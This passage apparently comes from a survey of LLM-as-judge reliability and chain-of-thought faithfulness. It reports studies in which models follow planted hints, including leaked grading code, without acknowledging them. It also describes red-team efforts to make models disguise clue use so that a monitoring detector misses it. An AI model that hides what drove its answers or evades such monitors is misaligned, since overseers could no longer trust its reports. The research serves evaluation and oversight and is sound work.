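| Labels | Accuracy of kept labels | Share of answers kept |
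|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 77.4% → 81.1% | 98.2% → 85.6% |
| Five categories | 59.3% → 64.1% | 92.8% → 54.0% |

Even when all ten runs agreed, about 19% of the two-way labels and 36% of the five-way labels differed from the experts'. The figures imply that the labels dropped by the stricter rule were right about 52% of the time with two categories and 53% with five. For two-way grading, that is no better than guessing, so it makes sense to send those answers to a person. With five categories, the unanimous labels were about 11 points more accurate than the dropped ones, so the stricter rule gives up a lot of coverage for a modest improvement.

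Repeated sampling is most useful for removing random variation, and a few samples remove most of it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recommends starting with three to five votes because further votes can't correct errors the judge makes consistently.

Random variation depends on the task as well as the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges at temperature 0 on pairs of responses. A Claude Haiku model's verdicts varied at a rate of only 0.13%, but Sonnet 4.5's varied at 5–10%, although Claude judges had been very steady in Bloom. Many individual verdicts can also change while the overall score barely moves. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the Arena-Hard benchmark's judge unchanged, and 21.2% of the outcomes for single prompts changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved it by up to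 four points. A stable overall score is therefore little help in identifying which transcripts failed.

### When several judges agree

A panel of judges can cancel out errors that only one judge makes, but judges often make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for the effective number of votes, these ten judges are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored these shared errors.

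Clearer instructions can increase agreement among judges without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the wording of rubrics increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people. Judges can interpret an ambiguous criterion in different ways, and a clearer one may lead them all to the same interpretation, whether or not people share it. Anyone who revises a rubric until the judges agree needs human labels to find out whether the revision helped.

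How well LLM judges agree with people also depends on the type of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on the same answers to cultural questions. For answer quality, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% of the agreement among the people themselves. For two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66%.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an even larger gap in judgments of short stories. A panel of model judges preferred reasoning models' stories to those of other models 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them only 55.2% of the time. All five judge configurations shared this preference, so switching between them would not have removed it. The same judging method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so a judge that has passed a test against human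 ratings may need retesting when the texts come from newer models.

Human raters do not always provide a single standard for checking machine scores. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently rated 50 answers and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. For a safety test, knowing that the judges err towards leniency may be more useful than knowing their average agreement with both clinicians.

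### The length of a judge's analysis

Longer analyses can shift a judge's scores in either direction. The judge that Yuan and colleagues used gave lower validity scores when its analyses were longer, even to human-written items that were presumably sound. But longer analyses also went with higher scores for how well an item matched the skill it was meant to test.

Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that harder items are longer and need longer analyses, which give the judge more chances to wrongly find fault with the item. A longer analysis also mentions more words related to the skill, which makes the item seem a better match. When they held the length of the analysis constant, the item's difficulty and length no longer had a significant effect on either score. The pattern was similar when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The correlations were weak, however, and the strongest one for validity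 was about −0.17.

BenchMaker's correction for length is meant to offset the tendency of longer analyses to come with lower scores. If an extra 100 words lowered the score by 0.1, a generator whose items received analyses 50 words longer than average would get 0.05 back. The correction could be too large, because a judge that finds a real defect also has more to explain, and the generator would then get back points it should have lost. Checking a sample of long analyses by hand would show how often the judge was right.

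### Grading proofs

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test for a judge that reasons, because one gap can invalidate everything after it. To build such a test, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started with correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People then inserted errors designed to lose particular marks, producing 48 flawed solutions with grades from 0 to 7.

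Ospanov and colleagues then automated the process. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a correct proof, a marking scheme and a target for each part of the score, and it wrote a proof with errors to match and a justification of the grade. The same model criticised and revised the result until it had accepted the proof several times in a row or run out of rounds. Each proof came with a grade, so nobody had to assign one afterwards.

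Two experts checked 50 of these machine-made proofs. The attached grade matched the expert grade exactly for 67% and was within one mark for 83%. That is good enough for many purposes, but about one grade in six was off by at least two marks. A developer would want to find those grades before using the set as an answer key, and the model's check of its own work can't identify them.

For the human-made set, Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 models in this comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

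With the reference material, taking the most common of 16 grades by vote scored about 5% higher than using a single grade and 2% higher than using the mean. The mean was more useful in the results on judgment distributions because the task there was ranking, and it preserved small differences between texts. Ospanov and colleagues instead rounded the mean to a whole grade. Proof grades can also fall into two groups. Suppose ten samples notice a fatal gap and give 2, while six overlook it and give 7. The mean rounds to 4, which neither reading of the proof supports, while the vote gives 2. The low temperature of 0.1 also left little variation for either method to use.

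Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a method that makes the judge consider every grade. The judge argues for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, focusing more on the promising or uncertain ones. This keeps it from committing to whatever grade its first analysis suggests. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.46 with the best voting prompt to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66.

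These judges find real students' work even harder to score. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school exam answers to 14 problems. Four models compared each answer with a reference solution and a rubric, reasoned through the steps, and then gave a score. The best model matched the expert's score on only 37.9% of answers and was off by at least two points on 26.3%. On a sample of 50 answers, a second human grader matched the first 82% of the time and was never off by two points.

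In the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points, its most common error was giving credit that the rubric did not justify. It also often accepted logical gaps that the human graders penalised. Repeated sampling would not remove such errors if the judge is lenient every time.

The same judges did better on 224 machine-written answers to the same problems, which people graded in the same way. Gemini's exact matches rose from 37.7% to 67.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 33.9% to 51.6%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to human mistakes being more varied and less predictable. A different mix of grades could explain part of the gap, since a fully correct solution is easier to mark. But Ospanov and colleagues also found that models agreed slightly less with the correct grades on human-made flawed proofs than on machine-made ones. A developer who tests a judge only on machine-written answers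 is therefore likely to overestimate how well it will grade human ones.

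## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Developers often keep the reasoning a model writes along with an answer key or a score. Someone may then use that reasoning to check the key, or to explain why a judge gave a refund transcript an 8. These two uses have different requirements, and people often confuse them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build chain of thought into a model or dataset also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 16 of 42, or 38%.

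### Three properties of a rationale

A rationale can have valid steps, support the stated answer, or be faithful, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. The examples below use the original jacket question, whose correct answer is B (€75).

| Only property present | Rationale | Stated answer | What led the model to that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | "A quarter of €80 is €20, so the price rises to €100. A quarter of €100 is €25, so it falls to €75." | C (€80) | C was the answer in every example in the prompt |
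| Supports the answer | "Equal changes cancel, so the jacket costs €80 again." | C (€80) | The user had suggested C |
| Faithful | "The changes add up to a 50% cut, so the jacket costs €40. That isn't an option, so I'll guess." | D (€85) | The model made this calculation, found no match and guessed |

Checking a key requires valid steps that lead to it. It doesn't matter whether the model used those steps, since a sound calculation proves the answer. If the only worry is that the model printed the wrong letter after solving the problem, checking that the rationale supports the answer is enough.

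An explanation of a judge's score must be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the judge reached the score. A judge might mark a transcript down for its clumsy English and then write a sensible analysis of the refund clerk's failure to get approval. Every statement in the analysis could be true, but a developer who relied on it would fix the wrong problem. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) likewise distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its apparent plausibility and its usefulness to the reader, and warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can create unjustified confidence.

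A correct answer doesn't guarantee valid steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works, but it tried just one set of numbers for n = 2 before claiming that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its example for n = 1 is also wrong in the published extract, because a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2 make the left side 15 and the right side 8.

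Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in solutions that reached the correct answer to 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. They compared three pairs of models, each from the same developer, and the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary model in every pair. When models retried the problems where a shortcut had been found, 65% of the new solutions had one, compared with 18.8% across all the problems. Several samples can therefore agree on a correct key without any of them proving it.

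### Tests that interfere with the reasoning

Reading a rationale can't reveal what caused the answer, so researchers test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect. The first four tests in this table come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023).

| Test | What the researcher does | Evidence that the reasoning matters or is faithful | Main limit |
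|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The answer changes | Steps the model didn't need may still be accurate |
| Inserted mistake | Corrupts a step and lets the model continue | The answer follows the mistake | An unchanged answer may mean the model corrected the mistake |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning | The answer stays the same | It also stays the same if the model ignores the reasoning |
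| Filler text | Replaces the reasoning with dots | Accuracy falls | It doesn't show which steps mattered |
| Planted hint | Adds a clue that changes the answer | The reasoning acknowledges the clue | It covers only the influence that the researcher planted |
| Mirrored questions | Asks "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" | The answers are opposite | Consistent answers can still have unstated causes |
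| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget what a step states | The answer changes | The training may also damage other knowledge |

In an example from Lanham and colleagues, a model calculates 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. The inserted-mistake test changes 120 to 100. If the final answer also becomes 100, the model relied on the written result.

Lanham and colleagues found that answers to questions from AQuA and LogiQA, which test algebra and logic, depended most on the written reasoning. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the same work, reports that answers depended least on the reasoning in two sets of questions that mainly test knowledge. Filler text didn't reproduce the benefit of reasoning, so extra computation alone could not explain it. Paraphrasing the reasoning gave no sign that the exact wording was responsible either.

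Larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most tasks, which Lanham and colleagues interpreted as lower faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions this interpretation. A strong model can answer the jacket question correctly without writing anything, so cutting its reasoning short won't change the answer. The early answering test would then score the reasoning as less faithful even if the written arithmetic accurately described the model's calculation.

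The tests also measure different kinds of dependence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that early answering tests whether a model needs its reasoning, while an inserted mistake tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. A model might not need a step but still follow it if it contains a mistake. A model may also settle on an answer long before it stops writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence of this from Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative".

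Unlearning changes the model's parameters instead of the text. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's parliament with a rationale that includes the fact that Canberra is the capital. Researchers train the model to forget that fact and ask again. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, applied this method to four models and four multiple-choice datasets. Unlearning key steps often changed the answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that supported the new one. The steps that most affected the answers did not match those that people found plausible, so a reader can't reliably tell which steps are important.

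The text-based and parameter-based measures are related but not interchangeable. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to score better on a text-based test also improved its parameter-based score in 40 of 48 cases, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

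### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added a biasing feature to a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers moved towards the biased option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the bias. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this refutes the simple view that the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

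In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer written into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and grading code that revealed the answer. Young (2026) reports their main result in *Lie to Me*: when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

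A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge. The Anthropic study corrected for this by assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the options. Suppose that after a wrong hint, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the two other available options five times. About five of the 30 switches are then probably due to chance. If ten of the 30 responses acknowledge the hint, the raw acknowledgment rate is 10/30, or 33%, and the corrected rate is 10/25, or 40%.

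This correction is too small when a model can rule out some options. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 GPQA Diamond questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints towards the correct answers, those 16 switches could have been attributed to the hints, and the model would have looked unfaithful for not mentioning them.

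Young repeated the hint test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, using only hints towards wrong answers. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six different hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged the hint presented as their own earlier answer, at 35.5%. Model family and training method predicted the rates better than model size did.

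Reasoning models generally do better than ordinary ones on this test. In *Inference time compute more faithful*, a 2025 research note by Chua and Evans, two reasoning models acknowledged cues much more reliably than six other models, which often acknowledged almost none. But newer models don't always improve on older ones. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post, reports a replication on 30 models in which the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. Developers release only a summary of the reasoning for these and many other recent models, so the summariser may have removed some acknowledgments.

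The replication also contradicts the claim in Anthropic's documentation that recent Claude models hardly use such hints any more. All ten Claude models tested still followed them, though less often when the hint was wrong. A person designed the experiments and an automated research system ran them. The post gives its basic conclusions about an 85% chance of being accurate.

All 30 models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap came from models that could have found the correct answer without the hint. Excluding questions that a model solved at least once in five attempts without the hint reduced the median gap to 19 points. When a model writes a rationale with the answer key already in its prompt, the key is effectively a correct hint, and the model may produce a derivation that never mentions it. The derivation can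 still be useful for checking the key, but it is not evidence that the model reached the answer independently.

### The same reasoning under different classifiers

A person or program also has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases. The second added a panel of three judge models for cases without a match, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and found that it did in 69.7% of cases.

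The overall figures hide much larger disagreements about particular hints:

| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's or user's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For opinion hints, the panel method counted 883 responses as faithful that Claude did not, while Claude counted only two that the panel did not. Many of the 883 presumably mentioned the professor and then gave an independent argument for the professor's answer. Whether they are faithful depends on whether the argument or the professor's opinion led to the model's answer, which readers can't tell from the text alone. The phrase-search results need some caution because the breakdown by hint implies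 an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. The other two classifiers' figures are consistent with their totals.

The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. For DeepSeek-R1, the panel method gave 94.8% and Claude 74.8%, both far above the 39% in the Anthropic study. The 2026 replication came close to 39% when Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, judged the transcripts, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher rate for the same transcripts. The classifier therefore probably explains much of the difference. It can't explain all the discrepancies, because R1 also followed wrong hints much less often in the replication than in the original study.

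The rate also depends on which trials are counted. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that 11 models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of trials. This figure isn't comparable with Young's rates because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. When the prompt told models to look for hints and report them, they did so in every trial with a hint and in 68.2% of control trials, which had none. Mehta detected acknowledgments with keywords, including "hint", so part of the 68.2% may be false matches on responses such as "there are no hints here".

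Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and in the ordinary condition they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as a sign that the models had noticed the hints and left them out of their written reasoning. But the models could have found the hint by rereading the prompt after the question drew attention to it. Asking a judge to explain an earlier score has the same problem, because the judge produces a new explanation rather than retrieving a record of the old decision.

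### What the final answer leaves out

An evaluation log may omit a reasoning model's chain of thought and keep only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option suggested by a hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
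| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both parts | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither part | 11.8% |

The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, but in 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained a keyword.

A short answer leaves out most of the chain of thought, whatever its content, and a text of several thousand tokens has many more chances to contain a keyword. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", also occur in ordinary reasoning. These figures therefore don't show that the models were hiding anything. Still, a developer who stores only the final explanation from a reasoning model will often lose the part that mentions an influence, and in about one case in eight neither the chain of thought nor the final explanation mentioned it.

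### Questions without planted hints

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Fifteen models answered each question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. One answer in each pair must be yes and the other no, so a model that keeps giving the same answer to both contradicts itself.

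Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. One of those incorrect responses included the argument that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, an objection that was absent from its response to the first question.

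To exclude random errors, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model's answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
3. The question with lower accuracy had a correct answer that went against this leaning.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. These rates are far lower than those in the hint studies, but the denominators differ. The hint-study rates cover only cases in which a known influence changed the answer, whereas most of the mirrored pairs may involve no such influence.

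The rates also depended on how well the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in an earlier version of the dataset, and from 0.04% to 13.5% after further checks. When the team drew more samples for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

Changed wording might lead the model to recall different facts. If a model recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, each rationale could accurately describe how it reached that answer. In the typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs differed in their facts but not in their argument, so recall could explain many of them. In 18% of the pairs, the model kept the facts and changed only the argument, which is harder to explain by recall. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the yes-or-no bias in the models'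 internal activations before the reasoning began.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) moved further from artificial tests by starting with prompts from real conversations. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses per prompt, and an investigator model picks out surprising behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

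One prompt contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, in one case as 2 to 9. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

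Karvonen and colleagues ran most of their experiments without extended reasoning. When they used reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible chain of thought, including cases of unfaithful reasoning. They don't give a rate comparable to those in the hint studies. An agent with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the effects of edits no better than one that saw only the transcript.

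The same approach can test a judge's explanation. Suppose a judge gives the refund clerk an 8 and explains that it "knew the approval rule and paid anyway". The tester can delete the rule from the clerk's instructions and have the judge score the transcript 30 more times. If the scores stay near 8, the clerk's knowledge of the rule probably didn't produce them. If they fall, the explanation has support, provided the edit didn't change anything else that affects the score.

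### When the model needs to write its reasoning

Some researchers dispute that an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that studies based on hints confuse leaving something out with misrepresenting it, and that nobody should expect a model's internal computation to translate completely into a sequence of sentences. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model omits a hint because it gains nothing by repeating what is already in the prompt, whereas it needs to write down intermediate results.

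METR also argues that if a model can't do a task without written reasoning, the text has to carry information about how it does the task. To test this, METR replaced multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only problems that the model failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied clues to the answers, writing 131 in total. Some stated the number, while others hid it in a calculation or a riddle.

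For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the number without any reasoning. If the model almost always succeeded, it didn't need to write anything about the clue. If it succeeded at most 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring chain of thought.

METR also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because the story about the dream is false, but it passes the relaxed one because the whole calculation is visible.

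Models were unreliable under the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful cases among 21,272 runs in which the clue required chain of thought, and those may have been genuine solutions. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar contrast between simple and complex hints in 11 models from six families.

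Reasoning that fails both standards can still be informative. METR used OpenAI's o3 as a detector, giving it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asking whether the model that wrote the reasoning had really solved the problem. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and recognised 96.2% of the genuine solutions. It caught 99% even when the clue was so easy that the model needed no reasoning to understand it. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make models disguise their use of clues, but the disguised reasoning looked so odd that the detector still recognised it.

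At these rates, most flags could be wrong in a search for rare behaviour. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. METR also had to instruct the models forcefully to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often ignored them otherwise. These instructions may have made the clues more prominent in the reasoning. The runs with and without clues also came from different kinds of prompt, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

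METR's results are strong evidence against dismissing written reasoning altogether, especially for long calculations and plans. They are less reassuring about models used as judges, because a model can form an impression of a text's style, length or politeness without working through any steps, and that impression could affect a score from 1 to 10 without appearing in the analysis. METR also says that written reasoning may not reveal simple influences, such as an applicant's membership of a protected group when a model reviews a CV.

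A statement in a stored rationale that the model followed a hint, or a visibly illogical step, is therefore a good reason to distrust the answer, while a rationale without such problems is a much weaker reason to trust it. Arcuschin and colleagues also recommend using rationales in this asymmetric way.

### Scanning for reasoning that doesn't match its answer

Most faithfulness tests require new runs of the model, which may be impossible for an old transcript. Software can still check whether the reasoning supports the answer. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner for this purpose, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reads the question, the reasoning and the answer. It looks for six kinds of mismatch:

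- **Absent reasoning:** the text only restates the question or offers a general preamble.
- **Contradictory reasoning:** the text argues for incompatible conclusions.
- **Apparent confusion:** the text doesn't build towards any conclusion.
- **Reversal:** the conclusion points one way and the answer another.
- **Abandonment:** the answer ignores considerations that the reasoning raised.
- **Perfunctory reasoning:** the text is too thin to have produced such a specific answer.

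The scanner would flag a rationale that reaches €75 when the answer given is €80. It doesn't check facts or try to infer what happened inside the model, so it should pass the rationale that reaches €80 by cancelling the percentages, even though the calculation is wrong and the user's suggestion was the real cause of the answer.

Santano validated the scanner on 60 transcripts, mostly real transcripts from a safety test, some of them edited to introduce a mismatch. Precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.71, so nearly all the flags were right, but the scanner missed 29% of the mismatches. It correctly identified none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning, though it may have flagged some of them under another label. Apart from a few borderline cases, the set has only 32 mismatches, so the true recall could be from about 54% to 84%.

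Santano then scanned transcripts of three models from several safety tests. The share of transcripts with a mismatch ranged from 0% to 26%. On open-ended moral questions, it was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training, it was 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Santano suggests that some models cut their reasoning short when they only have to print a letter. But Google supplies only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and a summary can omit the step that connects the reasoning to the answer. The validation transcripts were also open-ended, so they don't show how often the scanner wrongly flags transcripts of multiple-choice questions. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged transcripts, and some that passed, before treating 26% as a property of the model.

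## What makes written reasoning more faithful

A developer who takes an answer key from a majority vote can keep one of the winning samples as its rationale, but the vote may not make that rationale more likely to be faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a very large increase in faithfulness for one of the four models tested, but the increase probably comes from a measurement error.

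### Mehta's experiment with repeated samples

Mehta had each model write one, five and 20 chains of thought for each of 100 GSM8K word problems, at temperature 0.7. Mehta tested faithfulness with a version of early answering, in which the model also had to give the final number at temperature 0 without any explanation. A chain scored 1 if its answer differed from this early answer and 0 if the two matched, so an average of 0.4 means reasoning changed the answer in 40% of chains.

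| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

GPT-5.2 gained accuracy while its faithfulness score stayed roughly flat. Claude's accuracy fell slightly, which could easily be chance, while its faithfulness score more than tripled with five samples. Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to write several chains, second-guessing answers it first got right.

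That explanation doesn't work if the chains are separate samples, because no chain affects the others. Let f be the probability that a single chain for a given problem scores 1. The expected average over N chains is then Nf/N = f, whatever N is. More samples only make the estimate of f more precise. Over 100 problems, chance might move a score of 0.27 by about 0.09 in either direction, but not by 0.62.

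A vote can change how faithful the developer's chosen rationale is, because it favours some chains over others. But Mehta defines the score as a share of all the chains, including those that lost the vote, so the vote can't affect it. Something in the measurement must therefore have changed between one sample and five.

Failed requests are one possible explanation. If an early answer came back empty and the software compared it anyway, it would differ from the answer in every chain and score 1. About 85% of Claude's early answers would have had to fail to raise 0.27 to 0.891. That is a high failure rate, but the data show other signs of trouble. Claude's accuracy of 74.3% can't come from any total of 75 to 100 problems, so at least 26 of the 100 seem to be missing from that figure. The error ranges are also too narrow. With one chain for each of 100 problems, a score of 0.540 should have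 a 95% range of about 0.44 to 0.64, but Mehta gives 0.50 to 0.58.

Even the single-sample scores are doubtful, because 78% is very low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on grade-school problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 88.6% in Pushkin and colleagues' tests. The software that extracted the answers probably caused the low scores. Mehta cut chains off at 1,024 tokens, and if the software found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text. If a solution to the jacket question broke off after "the price rises to €100", the software would record 100. The answer would count as wrong, and the chain would count as faithful because the early answer, 75, is different. With one sample, Claude had 22 wrong answers and 27 chains that scored 1, so misread answers could account for most of its faithfulness score.

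One of Mehta's examples looks like such an error. A babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes, so the answer is $10. Three of five samples supposedly answered 12, which Mehta attributes to rounding. But 12 × 5/6 is exactly 10, so there is nothing to round. The software could have picked up 12, the hourly wage, from the written steps.

DeepSeek's scores are easier to interpret because almost all its answers were right. At least 42 of its 44 single chains that scored 1 reached the correct answer, so the early answers to those problems were wrong or misread. Writing out the steps apparently helped DeepSeek on many problems. Like other early-answering tests, this one provides evidence that the model needed its reasoning, but that is only part of faithfulness.

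### Comparing the winning chains with the rest

Mehta also describes two ways in which voting could affect faithfulness. Voting would tend to remove unfaithful chains if their answers differ from one another, but would favour them if they all come from the same strong bias toward one answer. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but testing them requires comparing the chains that reached the winning answer with the other chains for the same problem.

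Suppose a model writes ten chains for the jacket question. Six answer €75, and three of those are faithful. The other four give different answers, and all are faithful. Although the vote improves the answer, a rationale picked at random from the winning side has only a 50% chance of being faithful, compared with 70% across all ten chains.

Mehta's version of early answering can't make this comparison, because its score depends only on the final answer. If the majority answer matches the early answer, every winning chain scores 0 and every losing chain scores 1, whatever reasoning they contain. A sound experiment would need several tests of the reasoning itself, such as inserting mistakes, truncating chains and planting hints. It should also use the same pool of chains for every vote size on a given problem, count missing answers separately, and have a person check a sample of the extracted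 answers.

A developer can also select chains for faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* mentions a 2025 method by Li and others that weights each chain's vote by how much information the chain adds. A developer could instead test each winning chain for faithfulness and keep one that passes. If 30% of the chains are faithful, and the test passes 70% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others, 60% of the chains that pass are faithful (0.21/0.35).

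Doubling the share of faithful rationales would be worthwhile, but selection works only if some of the sampled rationales are faithful. For example, if the answer to every example in the prompt is C, this pattern may determine the answer in every sample without any of the rationales mentioning it.

### Tasks that need the steps, and steps that run

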